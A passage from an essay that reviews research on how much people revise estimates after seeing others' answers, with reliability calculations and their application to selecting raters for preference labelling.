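R is the variance of true weights between raters divided by the sum of that variance and the squared standard error. Suppose the average weight is 0.35, true weights have a standard deviation of 0.2, and a rater's own estimate is 0.05. With the standard errors above, R is 0.56 after five items, which gives her an adjusted estimate of 0.18. After 20 items, R is 0.83 and her adjusted estimate is 0.10. The same behaviour is stronger evidence of resistance when she has shown it more often. As a result, any fixed cutoff near 0 will mostly select raters with long records.

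Pulling each rater's estimated weight towards the average makes most sense if weights cluster around a single value. In the Zurich data they clustered near 0 and near 1, so few people had a weight near the average. Sorting raters into a few types might work better in such cases.

A project can also avoid regression to the mean by randomising what raters see. When several colleagues have already scored an item, the project shows the rater one of their scores at random and records how far it lies above or below their average. Because the choice is random, that difference is unrelated to the error in the rater's first answer. If her revised scores are higher when the score shown was above the average, the score shown caused the increase, and the slope of her revised scores on that difference estimates her weight.

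The face experiments also drew their group ratings at random, but relative to the participant's own rating. This fails at the ends of the scale, where a draw can fall outside it. Schnuerch and colleagues reversed the direction of such draws, so a participant who had given the top rating saw either the same rating or a lower one. Drawing from scores that the rater's colleagues really gave avoids this problem and doesn't require deceiving anyone.

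### A test on 861 crowd workers

Vande Kerckhove, Martin and colleagues (2016), in *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, tested how many revisions are needed before a personal weight is useful. They recruited 861 people through a crowdsourcing platform, 654 for the main experiment and 207 for a second one that measured how erratically people revise. In the main experiment, groups of six worked on 30 pictures. Some groups estimated what percentage of a picture was a given colour, and others estimated how many objects it contained, usually between 200 and 500. Each participant answered alone, saw the other five answers and revised, then saw the revised answers and revised again. More accurate answers earned a larger bonus.

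The researchers fitted two weights per person by least squares, one for each revision. Most were between 0 and 0.5, so people generally trusted themselves more than the group average. The second weight tended to be lower than the first, so weights from the two revisions are not interchangeable. In the colour task, more than half of the initial disagreement remained after both revisions.

Earlier researchers had usually tested such models on the same data they had used to fit them, which favours complicated models. Vande Kerckhove and colleagues instead fitted a person's weights on some pictures and predicted that person's final answers on others. They compared these predictions with those of a model in which nobody changes their answer. The personal weights predicted better when they were fitted on more than five pictures, and worse when they were fitted on fewer.

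Borrowing information from other people worked much better. Applying one typical pair of weights to everyone reduced the prediction error by 31% in the colour task and 18% in the counting task, and it needed no data about the individual. Once two or three of a person's earlier pictures were available, choosing the better of two typical pairs for that person reduced the error further. Adding more types helped only slightly, and with four the predictions in the colour task began to get worse. These results support shrinkage, or something like it, when a rater's record is short. They also suggest that accounting for differences between people improves predictions of their answers only a little, although someone can be hard to predict on single items and still have a clear average tendency.

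To find out how well any model could predict revisions, the researchers showed each of the 207 people in the second experiment ten pictures twice without telling them. The other five group members were artificial, and their answers came from real participants in earlier games. If a participant's initial answer changed between the two showings, the computer shifted the other five answers by the same amount, so the gaps between the answers stayed the same. Any remaining difference in how the participant revised was therefore due to their own inconsistency.

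This inconsistency came to 5.35 points in the colour task and 8.23 in the counting task, on a scale of 0 to 100. The model with one typical pair of weights had errors of about 8.1 and 9.7, calculated from the percentage improvements. Inconsistency therefore accounts for about 44% of the squared prediction error for colours and 72% for counting. Vande Kerckhove and colleagues conclude that it causes more than two thirds of the prediction error, but they compare root-mean-square errors, which can't be added as squared errors can. They point out that their measure somewhat understates the inconsistency in final answers, so the true shares could be higher. On either calculation, a large part of what a rater does on one item has no stable cause that a better model could find.

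The participants in this analysis were probably more consistent than the average crowd worker. The researchers kept only people who had completed more than 15 pictures and whose answers tracked the truth reasonably well, about two thirds of those in the main experiment. Raters on a commercial project might need more items.

The weights had no significant correlation with the five main personality traits, education or gender, so a questionnaire is unlikely to replace measuring them. They did correlate with improvement, as people who moved further in the first revision reduced their error more (correlations of 0.41 in the colour task and 0.22 in the counting task). Like the result for financial predictions, this shows how much people gain from revising, not whose first answers are best.

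### Whether the differences are more than chance

Measured weights can vary widely by chance even if raters don't differ. In *Crowd control*, participants answered 36 questions each, and some kept their first answer far more often than others. But a simulation in which everyone followed the same probabilistic rules produced a fairly similar spread. The researchers think people probably do differ, but chance could explain most of the spread in their data.

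Direct measurements of reliability are more encouraging, provided that people record a first answer. Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, collected data from 41 anchoring studies with 9,825 participants. In classical anchoring tasks, people see a number before giving their only answer. Someone who stuck close to the number on one item was barely more likely to do so on another, and the average correlation between items was about 0.13. The standard formula for combining k items with an average correlation r is

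reliability = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

For six items, the median number in these studies, this gives 0.46. A few studies did better, but their scores often correlated with the size of people's estimates, so they may have picked out people who give large numbers rather than people who follow anchors.

Röseler and colleagues left out studies in which people answer, receive advice and then revise, because earlier work had found those scores reliable. Rebholz, Röseler and Groß, in *Assimilation to External Cues*, compared these advice-taking tasks with anchoring tasks, using open data from three experiments with 344 participants in total. They found high reliability for advice taking and none for anchoring. The experiments also differed in ways such as subject matter and how informative the external number was, but these differences could not fully explain the gap.

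One likely reason is that a recorded first answer gives each person her own starting point. Without it, a researcher has to compare her with the true value or with other people's average, so everything peculiar to her opinion on that item affects the score. Röseler and colleagues suggest another possible reason, that the first answer acts as a second anchor. Scores would then measure whether people prefer their own number or somebody else's, and this preference may be more consistent than susceptibility to numbers in general. Researchers looking for resistant raters want to measure that preference anyway, but it means they can't assume that a reliable social weight predicts how a rater reacts to a suggestion she sees before forming any opinion.

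### The weight depends on what people see

The weight a person gives other answers depends on how far they are from her own, as well as on the type of display. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports six experiments that treated distance as continuous. People gave little weight to both very distant and very close advice, in the latter case often because they left their answer unchanged. Earlier studies had reported that people give advice less weight the further it is from their own opinion. The researchers suspected that this was incomplete because those studies had sorted either the distances or the weights into a few broad categories.

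In *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, by contrast, weights kept rising with distance. The two results conflict for distant answers, possibly because the tasks and scales differed, but in both, nearby answers get little weight. A rater who usually agrees with her colleagues will therefore tend to look resistant. Suppose everyone's weight is 0.2 plus 0.3 times the gap. A rater whose gaps are around 0.2 gets a weight of 0.26, and one whose gaps are around 1 gets 0.5, although both follow the same rule.

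A weight of 0 can also hide influence. Schultze and colleagues found that the closer advice was to people's initial answer, the more it raised their confidence in their final answer. A rater who keeps her score after seeing a colleague's nearly identical one may have taken it as confirmation.

People preferred answers above their own, and this preference was stronger when they saw a list of answers than when they saw an average. In the experiments in *Crowd control*, people also gave more weight to answers that agreed with each other. The description of the source can matter even more. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2023) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and tested which features of the people and tasks predicted the weight of advice. Only information that hinted at the quality of the advice predicted it independently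 of the other features. Telling some raters that a score comes from "a senior colleague" and others that it comes from "another rater" would therefore make their weights hard to compare.

A project can manage most of this by using one display for everybody, showing each rater about as many higher answers as lower ones, and adding distance and direction to the mixed-effects model. A rater's effect then measures how she differs from other raters who saw similar things.

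The effect of what raters saw earlier is harder to control. In the experiment that compared lists with averages, every group sometimes saw just one other person's answer, so the display on those questions was the same for all groups. But people who saw sorted lists on other questions moved their answers less on these questions than the other groups did. The researchers suggest that the lists may have weakened these people's trust in others' answers.

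Advice can also change later first answers. In *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025) asked students to estimate distances between European capitals. Across three experiments, receiving advice on some distances made people's first answers to others more accurate, especially when the advice was good. This is useful for training raters, but it also means that measuring social weights gradually reduces the independence it is meant to protect. If the aim is to collect independent first answers, it would be safer to measure the weights on a separate batch of items. In the first experiment, everyone began by estimating ten distances twice without any advice, which can serve as a repeat condition.

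### Adapting the measure to preference labels

With preference labels, social weight can't be calculated as a ratio of distances, because the rater only picks answer A or answer B. After seeing a colleague's label, she either keeps her choice or switches. Items on which the colleague agreed with her are uninformative, since a stubborn rater and a compliant one would both keep their choice. The natural measure is therefore the share of disagreements after which she switches.

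The reliability of this switching rate follows from the formula for R given above. Suppose raters switch on 30% of contradicted items on average, and their true rates have a standard deviation of 0.15, or a variance of 0.0225. A single yes-or-no outcome with probability 0.3 has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Over n items the chance variance is 0.21/n, so

reliability = 0.0225 / (0.0225 + 0.21/n)

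| Contradicted items | Typical chance error in the rate | Reliability | Chance that a rater with a true rate of 30% never switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 17% |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.08% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.91 | practically 0 |

The formula computes everyone's chance variance as if their true rate were exactly 30%. Allowing for differences in true rates raises the reliabilities slightly, to 0.38, 0.71 and 0.92.

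With five items per rater, observed switch rates vary more because of chance than because of true differences between raters. One in six average raters would never switch and so would look completely resistant. Shrinkage guards against this mistake by pulling each rater's estimate toward the group average. The estimate would be about 0.20 for a rater with no switches in five items, and about 0.10 for one with no switches in 20.

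These numbers depend heavily on the assumed spread of 0.15, which nobody seems to have measured for preference labels. If the true spread were 0.10, 20 items would give a reliability of only 0.49. Even at 0.15, one item carries very little information, since two outcomes from the same rater would correlate at about 0.11, close to what Röseler and colleagues found for anchoring tasks. Estimation tasks can measure social weight more reliably with the same number of items because they record how far people moved. A graded preference scale would recover some of that information but would also bring back the problem of scale ends.

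Raters also switch when nobody contradicts them. If a rater changes 10% of her labels when simply asked again, part of her 30% switch rate is ordinary wavering. Assuming she either adopts the colleague's label or judges the pair afresh, she adopts the colleague's label in (0.30 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or about 22%, of cases.

The 10% has to be measured on comparable pairs, because people waver most when two answers are about equally good, and those are also the pairs on which colleagues disagree. The cleanest design takes pairs on which a colleague's label contradicts the rater's first label and decides at random whether to show her the colleague's label. The difference between her switching rates with and without it is then the effect of seeing it. This comparison is noisier, so with 20 pairs in each condition and the same spread of 0.15 in the true differences, reliability falls from 0.68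 to 0.60.

Estimating a rater's social weight also takes a lot of labelling. If a colleague contradicts her on a quarter of all pairs, she has to give first answers on 160 pairs to produce 40 contradictions. A project could reduce that number by choosing pairs on which earlier raters were split, but those are the closest calls, where she may follow others more than she normally would.

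## Whether people who resist influence are more accurate

Measuring social weights is only useful if raters who resist influence give better first answers than raters who don't. The Zurich students who resisted seemed to give better first answers on some questions, but six questions are too few to show whether this holds generally. In theory, better-informed people should change their answers less. Later experiments partly confirm this, though the pattern is clearer when comparing individual answers than when comparing people. The most direct test found no difference in accuracy between people who resisted influence and people who didn't.

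### Why good information should make people harder to move

A person who wants to be as accurate as possible can draw on her own first answer and on the answers of others. Suppose the errors in these two sources are independent and have variances v_o and v_s. If she gives the others a social weight of w, the error in her revised answer has a variance of

(1 − w)²·v_o + w²·v_s

This is smallest when w = v_o / (v_o + v_s). The rule is easier to read in terms of precision, which is one divided by the variance. If p_o is the precision of her own information and p_s that of the social information, the best weight is

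w = p_s / (p_s + p_o)

*Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (Pilgrim and Becker, 2024) derives an equivalent rule. If p_s = 1, someone with p_o = 1 should move halfway. Someone with p_o = 4, whose typical error is half as large, should move a fifth of the way.

An observer can run the formula backwards and infer from a weight of 0.2 that the person's own information is four times as precise as the group's. But people act on the precision they believe they have. Someone with p_o = 1 who believes it is 4 also moves 0.2 of the way and looks just like an expert. Taking logarithms gives

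ln(w / (1 − w)) = ln(p_s) − ln(believed p_o)

so an error in self-assessment affects the weight as much as a real difference in knowledge. If these errors vary as much between people as the logarithm of true precision does, and are unrelated to it, the left-hand side correlates with that logarithm at −0.71. If they vary twice as much, the correlation is −0.45. It is weaker still if the least informed people overrate themselves most.

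Even if people knew exactly how well informed they were, it would still be hard to tell which single answers were more accurate. With normally distributed errors, a better-informed person with p_o = 4 gives a closer answer than a person with p_o = 1 only about 70% of the time.

The formula also never gives a weight of exactly 0, since even a poorly informed group knows something. Pilgrim and Becker reanalysed six earlier experiments and found that people who were accurate on other questions still tended to improve after learning what others thought. But the best weight can be 0 when errors overlap, as it is for the person with p_o = 4 if her errors correlate at 0.5 with the group's, perhaps because everyone read the same newspaper. Otherwise, the precision argument favours people who move a little over people who don't move at all.

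### The revision coefficient

In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) tested whether people who are more wrong revise their answers more. They recruited people online to estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal, the pennies in a photo, or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. In 13 networks of 40 people, each person had four neighbours. Participants first answered alone, then had two rounds in which they saw the average of their neighbours' answers and revised their own.

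The revision coefficient is the correlation between the error of a person's first answer and the distance they move, holding constant how far they started from their neighbours' average. Without that adjustment, the correlation would be hard to interpret, because people far from everyone else tend to be wrong and also have further to move. The coefficient was 0.25 overall and positive in all 13 networks, ranging from 0.06 to 0.47.

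A correlation of 0.25 is useful but modest. Among answers equally far from the neighbours' average, the quarter that people revised least would have errors roughly a third of a standard deviation smaller than average.

This was enough to reduce the error of the average answer from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations, and the error fell in 12 of the 13 networks. It barely changed in control groups, which revised without social information. When accurate people keep their answers and inaccurate people change theirs, the average moves towards the accurate answers. Averaging revised answers therefore has a milder version of the effect that Madirolas and de Polavieja achieved by selecting people.

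However, Becker and colleagues subtracted each person's average error and average revision before computing the overall coefficient. It therefore shows that a person revises her answers more on questions she gets badly wrong than on others, but it doesn't compare people with each other. The same person's errors on different kinds of questions were almost unrelated, with average correlations of 0.042 and 0.029 in the two sets of tasks.

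This experiment is evidence for trusting an answer that someone stood by, and the original method also worked answer by answer. The experiment offers little support for giving each rater a single weight, which means trusting the same person on other questions too.

Two experiments with clinicians found the same general pattern. In the first, reported in *The reduction of race and gender bias in clinical treatment recommendations* (Centola, Guilbeault and colleagues, 2021), 840 clinicians watched a video of an actor describing chest pain and estimated the patient's risk of a serious cardiac event within 30 days. The risk was 16% according to a standard scoring system. Clinicians in networks then saw their contacts' average estimate and revised twice. Those with larger initial errors tended to make larger revisions (correlation 0.66).

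That figure looks much stronger than 0.25, but the plotted relationship doesn't control for how far each clinician started from other people's estimates. Suppose the contacts' average is 40% and everybody moves exactly halfway towards it. A clinician who started at 90% is 74 points above the correct answer of 16% and moves 25 points, while one who started at 50% is 34 points above it and moves 5. The less accurate clinician revised five times as much, although both have a social weight of 0.5. Some of the 0.66 probably reflects this difference in starting distance.

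The second experiment, reported in *Experimental evidence for structured information–sharing networks reducing medical errors* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2023), involved 2,941 clinicians and seven written cases. Again, the less accurate clinicians made larger revisions. But the control group's results suggest that they would have revised a good deal even without seeing other people's answers. On an accuracy scale from 0 to 100, the least accurate quarter of clinicians improved by 16.9 points with social information and by 8.7 points without it. The most accurate quarter got slightly worse in both conditions, by 3.2 and 2.6 points. This pattern is consistent with regression to the mean, perhaps combined with some benefit from thinking again. Most clinicians worked on only one case, so the experiment doesn't show whether those who held firm would also be accurate on other cases.

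### Forecasters who move in small steps

The best evidence that revision habits can identify accurate people comes from a forecasting tournament, but its participants revised in response to news and never saw each other's answers. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analysed 515 people who gave probabilities for political events between 2011 and 2015 and could update each forecast at any time until the question closed. The researchers randomly split each person's questions into two halves, then compared revision habits on one half with accuracy on the other, so a lucky guess on one question couldn't create a link by itself.

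The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is 2·(1 − f)², where f is the probability the forecaster gave to the correct outcome. A perfect forecast scores 0 and a forecast of 50% scores 0.5. The average size of a person's updates had a correlation of 0.45 with their score on the other questions, so people who moved in smaller steps tended to be more accurate. In the researchers' model, a forecaster who typically moved by 10 percentage points would score 0.33, and one who typically moved by 31 points would score 0.39.

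People who revised in small steps owed most of their advantage to first forecasts that were already close to the truth, as the precision argument predicts. People who updated frequently started no closer than others, but their last forecasts were the most accurate. A project that needs good first answers should therefore favor people who make small revisions, while one that uses revised answers should also favor people who revise often.

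Atanasov and colleagues also counted how often people re-entered the forecast they had already given, which happened in 19% of forecasts. On its own, this habit had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After the researchers accounted for the size and frequency of updates, people who did it more often were slightly less accurate, starting with their first forecast. The habit was also unrelated to the size of a person's updates. Raters who move 5% of the way and raters who never move may therefore differ considerably, even though both have a social weight near 0.

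The tournament is limited evidence about social weights for two reasons. First, Atanasov and colleagues measured updates in percentage points, so someone who starts at 95% and turns out to be wrong has to make a large update. The size of updates therefore partly reflects how wrong the first forecasts were. A social weight divides by the distance to other people's answers, which removes some of that information. Second, the size of updates added little once a track record was available. Its coefficient fell from 0.098 to 0.024 after the researchers included people's accuracy on the first half of the questions. A project that can check some of a rater's labels will probably learn more from doing so than from watching her revise.

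### A direct test with no difference

In *Counteracting estimation bias and social influence to improve the wisdom of crowds* (2018), Kao, Berdahl and colleagues compared people who resisted influence with people who didn't. They asked 602 people in Princeton to guess how many objects were in a jar, which held 659. Each person then saw a number described as the average of up to 100 earlier guesses, and could guess again. A computer had actually drawn that number from between half and twice the person's first guess.

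Of the 602 people, 231 kept their first guess. Their guesses had practically the same distribution as those of the other 371 (p = 0.94), and no method of averaging was significantly more accurate for one group than for the other. The researchers concluded that there were no "hidden experts" among the people who resisted influence.

The sample was large enough to show whether people who resisted influence were more accurate. In the curves that Kao and colleagues fitted, the typical guess was about 560, or 15% too low. If the people who resisted had been right on average, their typical guess would have been about 30% higher than that of the others. The spread of the guesses implies a margin of error of roughly 13%, so the comparison should easily have detected a difference that large.

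However, the design may have made resistance less informative than it is in a real group. The computer drew the number each person saw from around her own first guess, so someone whose guess was far off still saw a number fairly close to it. In a real group she would have seen one far away, and keeping her guess would have required more conviction. Only the closest guess won a prize, which gave people less reason to move towards what they thought others were saying. The comparison also put everyone who moved at all into one group, though the original method would have counted many who moved only slightly as resistant. Still, resistance didn't help in a sample far larger than the Zurich one.

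### When resistance misleads

The link between resistance and accuracy depends on people having good reasons for their confidence. It is least likely to hold on questions that many people answer confidently but wrongly.

Girard, Pavlov and Wilson (2016), in *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, asked 52 students five questions, each with a right answer, a wrong answer and "I am not sure". A right answer earned 10 tokens, "I am not sure" earned 6 and a wrong answer earned nothing, so a definite answer was only worth choosing for students who were more than 60% sure. The students answered each question ten times and saw their neighbours' answers between rounds. Confidence made them hard to move, whether or not they were right. Those who started out right were right about 90% of the time afterwards. About half of those who started out unsure had the right answer by the end, compared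 with about a quarter of those who started out wrong.

One question was a well-known card puzzle about logical implication, on which 25% of first answers were right and 46% were wrong. After ten rounds, only 27% of students had it right. On another question, about whether a picture contained more white or black dots, 25% of first answers were also right, but most of the other students said they weren't sure, and 82% had it right by the end.

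These numbers suggest how far selection could help with two-way choices such as preference labels. Let R and W be the numbers of right and wrong first answers, and h_R and h_W the shares of people in each group who stick to them. Keeping only those who stick to their answers produces a correct majority if

R·h_R > W·h_W

The students' averages give an h_R of about 0.9 and an h_W of at most about 0.75, since some who started wrong may have ended up unsure. At 0.75, selection can overturn a wrong majority only if wrong answers outnumber right ones by less than 1.2 to 1, a majority of up to about 55%. The ratio on the card puzzle was 1.8 to 1, so selection would have left the wrong answer ahead while making the remaining people look more trustworthy.

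Excluding people who are generally easy to fool wouldn't help much. Nobody gave a wrong first answer on more than three of the five questions, and different students got different questions wrong. Five questions are too few to rule out lasting differences between students, but the wording of the question seemed to matter more than who answered it.

Resistance is also a poor sign of accuracy when the group is much better informed than any of its members. If p_s = 100, a rater with p_o = 1 should move 0.99 of the way and one with p_o = 4 should move 0.96. Good and mediocre raters then have nearly the same ideal weight, and a rater who moves only 0.2 of the way would need a precision of 400 to justify it. She is much more likely to be underestimating the group. This could easily happen when a project shows a new rater the consensus of several specialists.

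A similar problem arises when people's own information suddenly gets worse, as may have happened in the Brexit round of the financial predictions that Adjodah and colleagues analysed. Participants saw six months of price history and other people's predictions before revising their own. The researchers compared each revised prediction with two simple models, one based on the prices and one based on the other predictions, and selected their subsets by how much closer one model came than the other.

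In ordinary rounds, predictions that relied on prices were more accurate on average. Before the Brexit vote, subsets that relied more on prices lost much of their advantage over the whole crowd, while subsets that relied on other people kept theirs. One explanation is that price history had become a poor guide and the people who relied on it didn't notice. But this result comes from 52 pairs of predictions in a single round. It is also indirect evidence about resistant raters at best, because the measure compares two sources of new information, and a participant who ignored other people might have moved a long way towards the prices.

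A more ordinary problem is that some raters seem resistant only because they aren't paying attention. On a labelling platform, keeping the first answer is usually the quickest option, so a rater who wants to finish early will give other people's answers a weight of 0. Suppose 10 out of 100 raters never reconsider anything, and 9 of the 90 attentive ones resist influence. The project would find 19 resistant raters, 10 of them inattentive, so selecting for resistance would raise the share of inattentive raters from 10% to 53%. A project can catch inattentive raters by occasionally showing raters clear proof that their first answer was wrong, such as a failed test for a piece of code. Attentive raters who see this should nearly always change their answer.

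The numbers can also make resistant people look well informed when they aren't. Almaatouq and colleagues explain how this could happen with skewed answers. In their model, one randomly chosen person gets extra influence, and the group's estimate is

ω·(that person's answer) + (1 − ω)·(average of all answers)

where ω is between 0 and 1. Suppose the truth is 100, nine people say 80 and one says 1,000. The average is 172. If ω is one third and the chosen person said 80, the estimate falls to 141, which is much closer. This happens nine times out of ten, though the chosen person knows nothing special. Extra influence for a few people helps here because it dilutes the one absurd answer.

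Almaatouq and colleagues found the same pattern in the 687 group estimates they reanalysed. Groups in which everyone had similar influence were more accurate when a bell curve fitted the first answers better than a heavily skewed distribution, while concentrating influence helped when the skewed distribution fitted better. People who resist gain influence over a group's revised average by keeping their first answers, so the average may improve simply because influence has become less equal. Madirolas and de Polavieja largely avoided this problem by averaging the logarithms of answers and comparing each subgroup with random ones of the same size. A project that uses plain averages of scores would need a similar comparison.

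### Correcting the crowd instead of selecting people

Selecting the most resistant raters discards everyone else's answers, which can make the average less accurate even when the selected raters are better. Suppose 100 raters have independent errors with a variance of 1, and the 25 most resistant have errors with a variance of only 0.5. The variance of the average is 0.01 for the whole crowd and 0.02 for the selected raters, so if there is no shared bias, selection doubles the average squared error. If the crowd has a shared bias of 0.5 and the selected raters one of 0.3, the average squared errors are 0.26 and 0.11, and selection is clearly worthwhile. Whether resistant people are individually more precise therefore matters less than whether they avoid the crowd's shared bias. In the experiments by Becker and colleagues, only about 35% of people beat the average of their group, so a small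 set of good individuals can easily do worse than everyone together.

Kao and colleagues tackle the common mistake directly. They collected guesses for jars holding between 54 and 27,852 objects and found that the crowd was wrong in a regular way. If J is the true number, the median guess follows

ln(median) = 0.87·ln(J) + 0.68

Solving for J turns a median into a corrected estimate:

J = exp((ln(median) − 0.68) / 0.87)

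The correction raises a median of 560 to about 660, and a median of 5,000 to about 8,200. A similar correction for the arithmetic mean also accounts for guesses spreading out more as the number of objects grows. In simulations, the corrected mean stayed accurate after ten rounds in which people influenced each other, while the method that had been best without influence became unreliable.

This approach needs no information about individuals, but it does require answers to similar questions whose true answers are known. Kao and colleagues needed about 200 real guesses before the corrected estimates outperformed the usual averages. The bias must also be the same on the new questions. That is plausible for counting objects in jars, but the curve doesn't show how people misjudge the length of the Swiss border. Selecting people who resist influence avoids both requirements, which matters most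 when a question is unlike earlier ones.

For preference labels, the equivalent would be to measure how often raters choose the longer or more confident answer when it is wrong, then subtract that tendency from all the labels. This may be safer when the bias is easy to name and test. Weighting raters by their resistance to influence would be more useful for biases nobody has thought to look for, but only if resistant raters are less prone to them.

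### What accuracy means for a preference label

All of these experiments used questions with a true answer, and Almaatouq and colleagues limit their conclusions to numerical estimates of this kind. Some preference labels also have a fairly clear right answer. When only one of two model answers contains an arithmetic error, or only one of two programs passes its tests, a project can score each rater's first labels against the facts and check whether raters with low social weights were right more often. This test would be simple and cheap, but nobody seems to have published one.

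The test should compare answers as well as raters. If labels that raters keep when challenged are correct more often than labels they abandon, the project has reason to trust the ones they keep. But that wouldn't show that the same raters deserve more weight on other items. It would also help to include pairs in which the wrong answer sounds convincing, because firm raters are most likely to be wrong together on those pairs.

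The precision argument largely stops applying to matters of taste. A rater asked which of two poems she prefers knows far more about her own taste than her colleagues do. Her p_o is high and their p_s is close to zero, so she should hardly move, even if she knows little about poetry. A low weight then shows only that she has a firm opinion. A high weight may mean that she is deferring to others, or that she finds the poems equally good and doesn't mind which label the project records. In the second case, a rater who switches easily describes the pair more accurately than one who insists on a winner.

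Selecting for firm opinions can change the result without making it more accurate. Suppose 60% of raters mildly prefer a cautious answer and 40% strongly prefer a blunt one. Each rater then sees a label that contradicts their own, and 40% of the first group and 10% of the second switch. The raters who don't switch are evenly split, with 36% of the original raters on each side, so the majority for the cautious answer disappears. This change might be justified if strong preferences should count for more, but whether they should is a decision about whose wishes matter, and measuring resistance to influence can't settle it.

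The same applies to questions of value, such as whether a model should help with a legal but distasteful request. A rater may hold firm because she has thought about the issue for years or because she has never considered another view, and we can't tell which from how much she revises her answer.

A project can check some judgments of taste by changing the question. If it asks raters which answer most users would prefer, a survey of users can show which raters are right, and other raters' answers become useful evidence. A rater should then let those answers sway her more than she would if asked which answer she herself prefers. A weight measured under one instruction therefore can't simply be used under the other.

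Many real pairs of answers require raters to judge both correctness and style. In the example about the South African president, one answer named the wrong person and the other was wordy. A rater who refuses to change a single overall score might be defending a fact, a mistake about a fact, or her dislike of long answers. If the project asked about correctness and style separately, it could use resistance as possible evidence of accuracy on correctness and leave style to the raters' own preferences.

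## Whether susceptibility is a stable trait

A project that measures a rater's social weight on some items and applies it to others assumes that the weight belongs to the rater. Madirolas and de Polavieja didn't need this assumption, because they selected people separately for each question. It helps to think of a measured weight as a sum:

measured weight = average of all raters + general tendency + topic part + occasion part + noise

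The general tendency is how much a rater's susceptibility differs from other raters' across all topics and occasions. The topic part is how far she departs from that tendency on one kind of item, perhaps because she knows a lot about code. The occasion part reflects her mood, tiredness or effort that day. Changing what she sees, for instance from a colleague's label to a machine's suggestion, may add another part.

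Two susceptibility scores from the same session and topic can agree closely even if the rater has no general tendency to be swayed, because the topic and the occasion affect both scores. When scores on the same topic are taken months apart, they share only the effects of the general tendency and the topic. To isolate the general tendency, researchers would have to change both the topic and the occasion, and most experiments change one or neither.

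### Evidence for a trait

The strongest evidence comes from the Berlin Estimate AdjuStment Task, or BEAST, which takes about five minutes. A participant estimates how many animals are in a picture, sees another person's estimate and answers again. Her score is her average social weight. *Unleashing the BEAST* (2019), by the task's designers, reports that scores were consistent within the task and after nine months. They also correlated with behaviour in other social learning tasks and with questionnaires about conformity.

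de Groot, Hofmans and van den Bos (2024), in *Brain structure correlates of social information use*, give the correlation over nine months as 0.60. If scores follow a bell curve, a little over half of the people in the most resistant quarter would still be there nine months later, compared with a quarter by chance. That is long enough for many labelling projects. The participants were also fairly similar to paid raters. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Welcome to the demo of the BEAST*, they were Americans on the crowdsourcing platform Mechanical Turk who earned a dollar plus a bonus that depended on their decisions.

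The task removes much of what makes weights vary. In the version that de Groot and colleagues used, participants saw five pictures for six seconds each. They then saw another person's real estimate, chosen to be about 20% away from their own first answer in the direction of the truth. Everybody therefore faced about the same relative distance every time, whereas the distance varies for raters who compare labels with colleagues.

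Molleman, Tump and colleagues (2020), in *Strategies for integrating disparate social information*, showed 95 people three others' estimates at once, in four arrangements with five rounds each. The average of the three estimates was always about equally far from the participant's own, but the estimates were close together in one arrangement and spread out in the others. People moved 42% of the way towards the average when the three estimates were close together, but only 28% when one was near the participant's own and the other two were far away. Yet how far each person moved on average correlated at 0.76 or more between any two arrangements, so people who moved more than others in one arrangement tended to do so in the rest.

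A correlation of 0.76 between five-round averages implies that two single rounds from the same person correlate at about 0.39, so averaging four rounds is enough for a reliability of 0.7. But all the rounds came from one session with one kind of picture, so these figures include consistency specific to that topic and occasion.

In *Advice-Taking for Objective Face Age Estimates Relative to Subjective Face Trustworthiness Estimates*, Phillips, Weidemann and colleagues (2025) asked 177 people to estimate the ages of 24 faces and rate how trustworthy the same faces looked. Participants saw the average answer from an earlier study and could revise their own. On average, they gave that answer a weight of 0.54 for age and 0.39 for trustworthiness. Trustworthiness has no right answer, so this is the closest of these experiments to preference labels about taste.

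Their statistics also indicate how well one weight predicts the other. The weights had standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.32 and, judging by the reported test of the averages, the difference between a person's two weights had a standard deviation of about 0.27. If these figures describe people's averages, the correlation r between the two weights follows from

0.27² = 0.28² + 0.32² − 2·r·0.28·0.32

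which gives about 0.6. People who listened to others about age therefore tended to listen about trustworthiness too, in the same session and about the same faces. Distance had opposite effects, however. People whose first answers were further from the advice gave it more weight when judging age and less when judging trustworthiness.

The three correlations allow a rough guess at how general the tendency is. If five-round scores have a reliability of 0.76, a correlation of 0.60 after nine months means that about 79% of the consistent differences between people persist. If faces were as informative as animal pictures, 24 of them would give a reliability of about 0.94, so a correlation of 0.61 means that about 65% of the differences carry over to another kind of judgment. Subtracting the 21% that depends on the occasion and the 35% that depends on the topic leaves 44% for the general tendency,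 so even very precise weights would correlate at only about 0.44 between different topics months apart. This calculation combines three experiments with different people, and the true figure for raters may well be lower, since programming and medical questions have less in common than two judgments of the same face.

### Evidence against a trait

In the Zurich data, resistance seemed to depend on the question. Madirolas and de Polavieja compared the four questions on which their method had found a resistant subgroup, checking whether the same people had weights below 0.5 on both questions in each of the six pairs. Only the border and rape questions shared significantly more of these people than expected by chance. That overlap may itself be a coincidence, because even if resistance on one question were unrelated to resistance on another, at least one of six independent comparisons would pass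 a 5% threshold about 26% of the time.

However, the test would probably have missed a moderate trait. It used one revision per question, and on average only about 58 of the 144 students saw social information on both questions in a pair. If single revisions correlated at 0.39, as in the animal task, a comparison of this size would be significant about half the time. If they correlated at 0.2, it would be significant at most about a quarter of the time. Finding one significant pair out of six is therefore about as consistent with a weak general tendency as with none.

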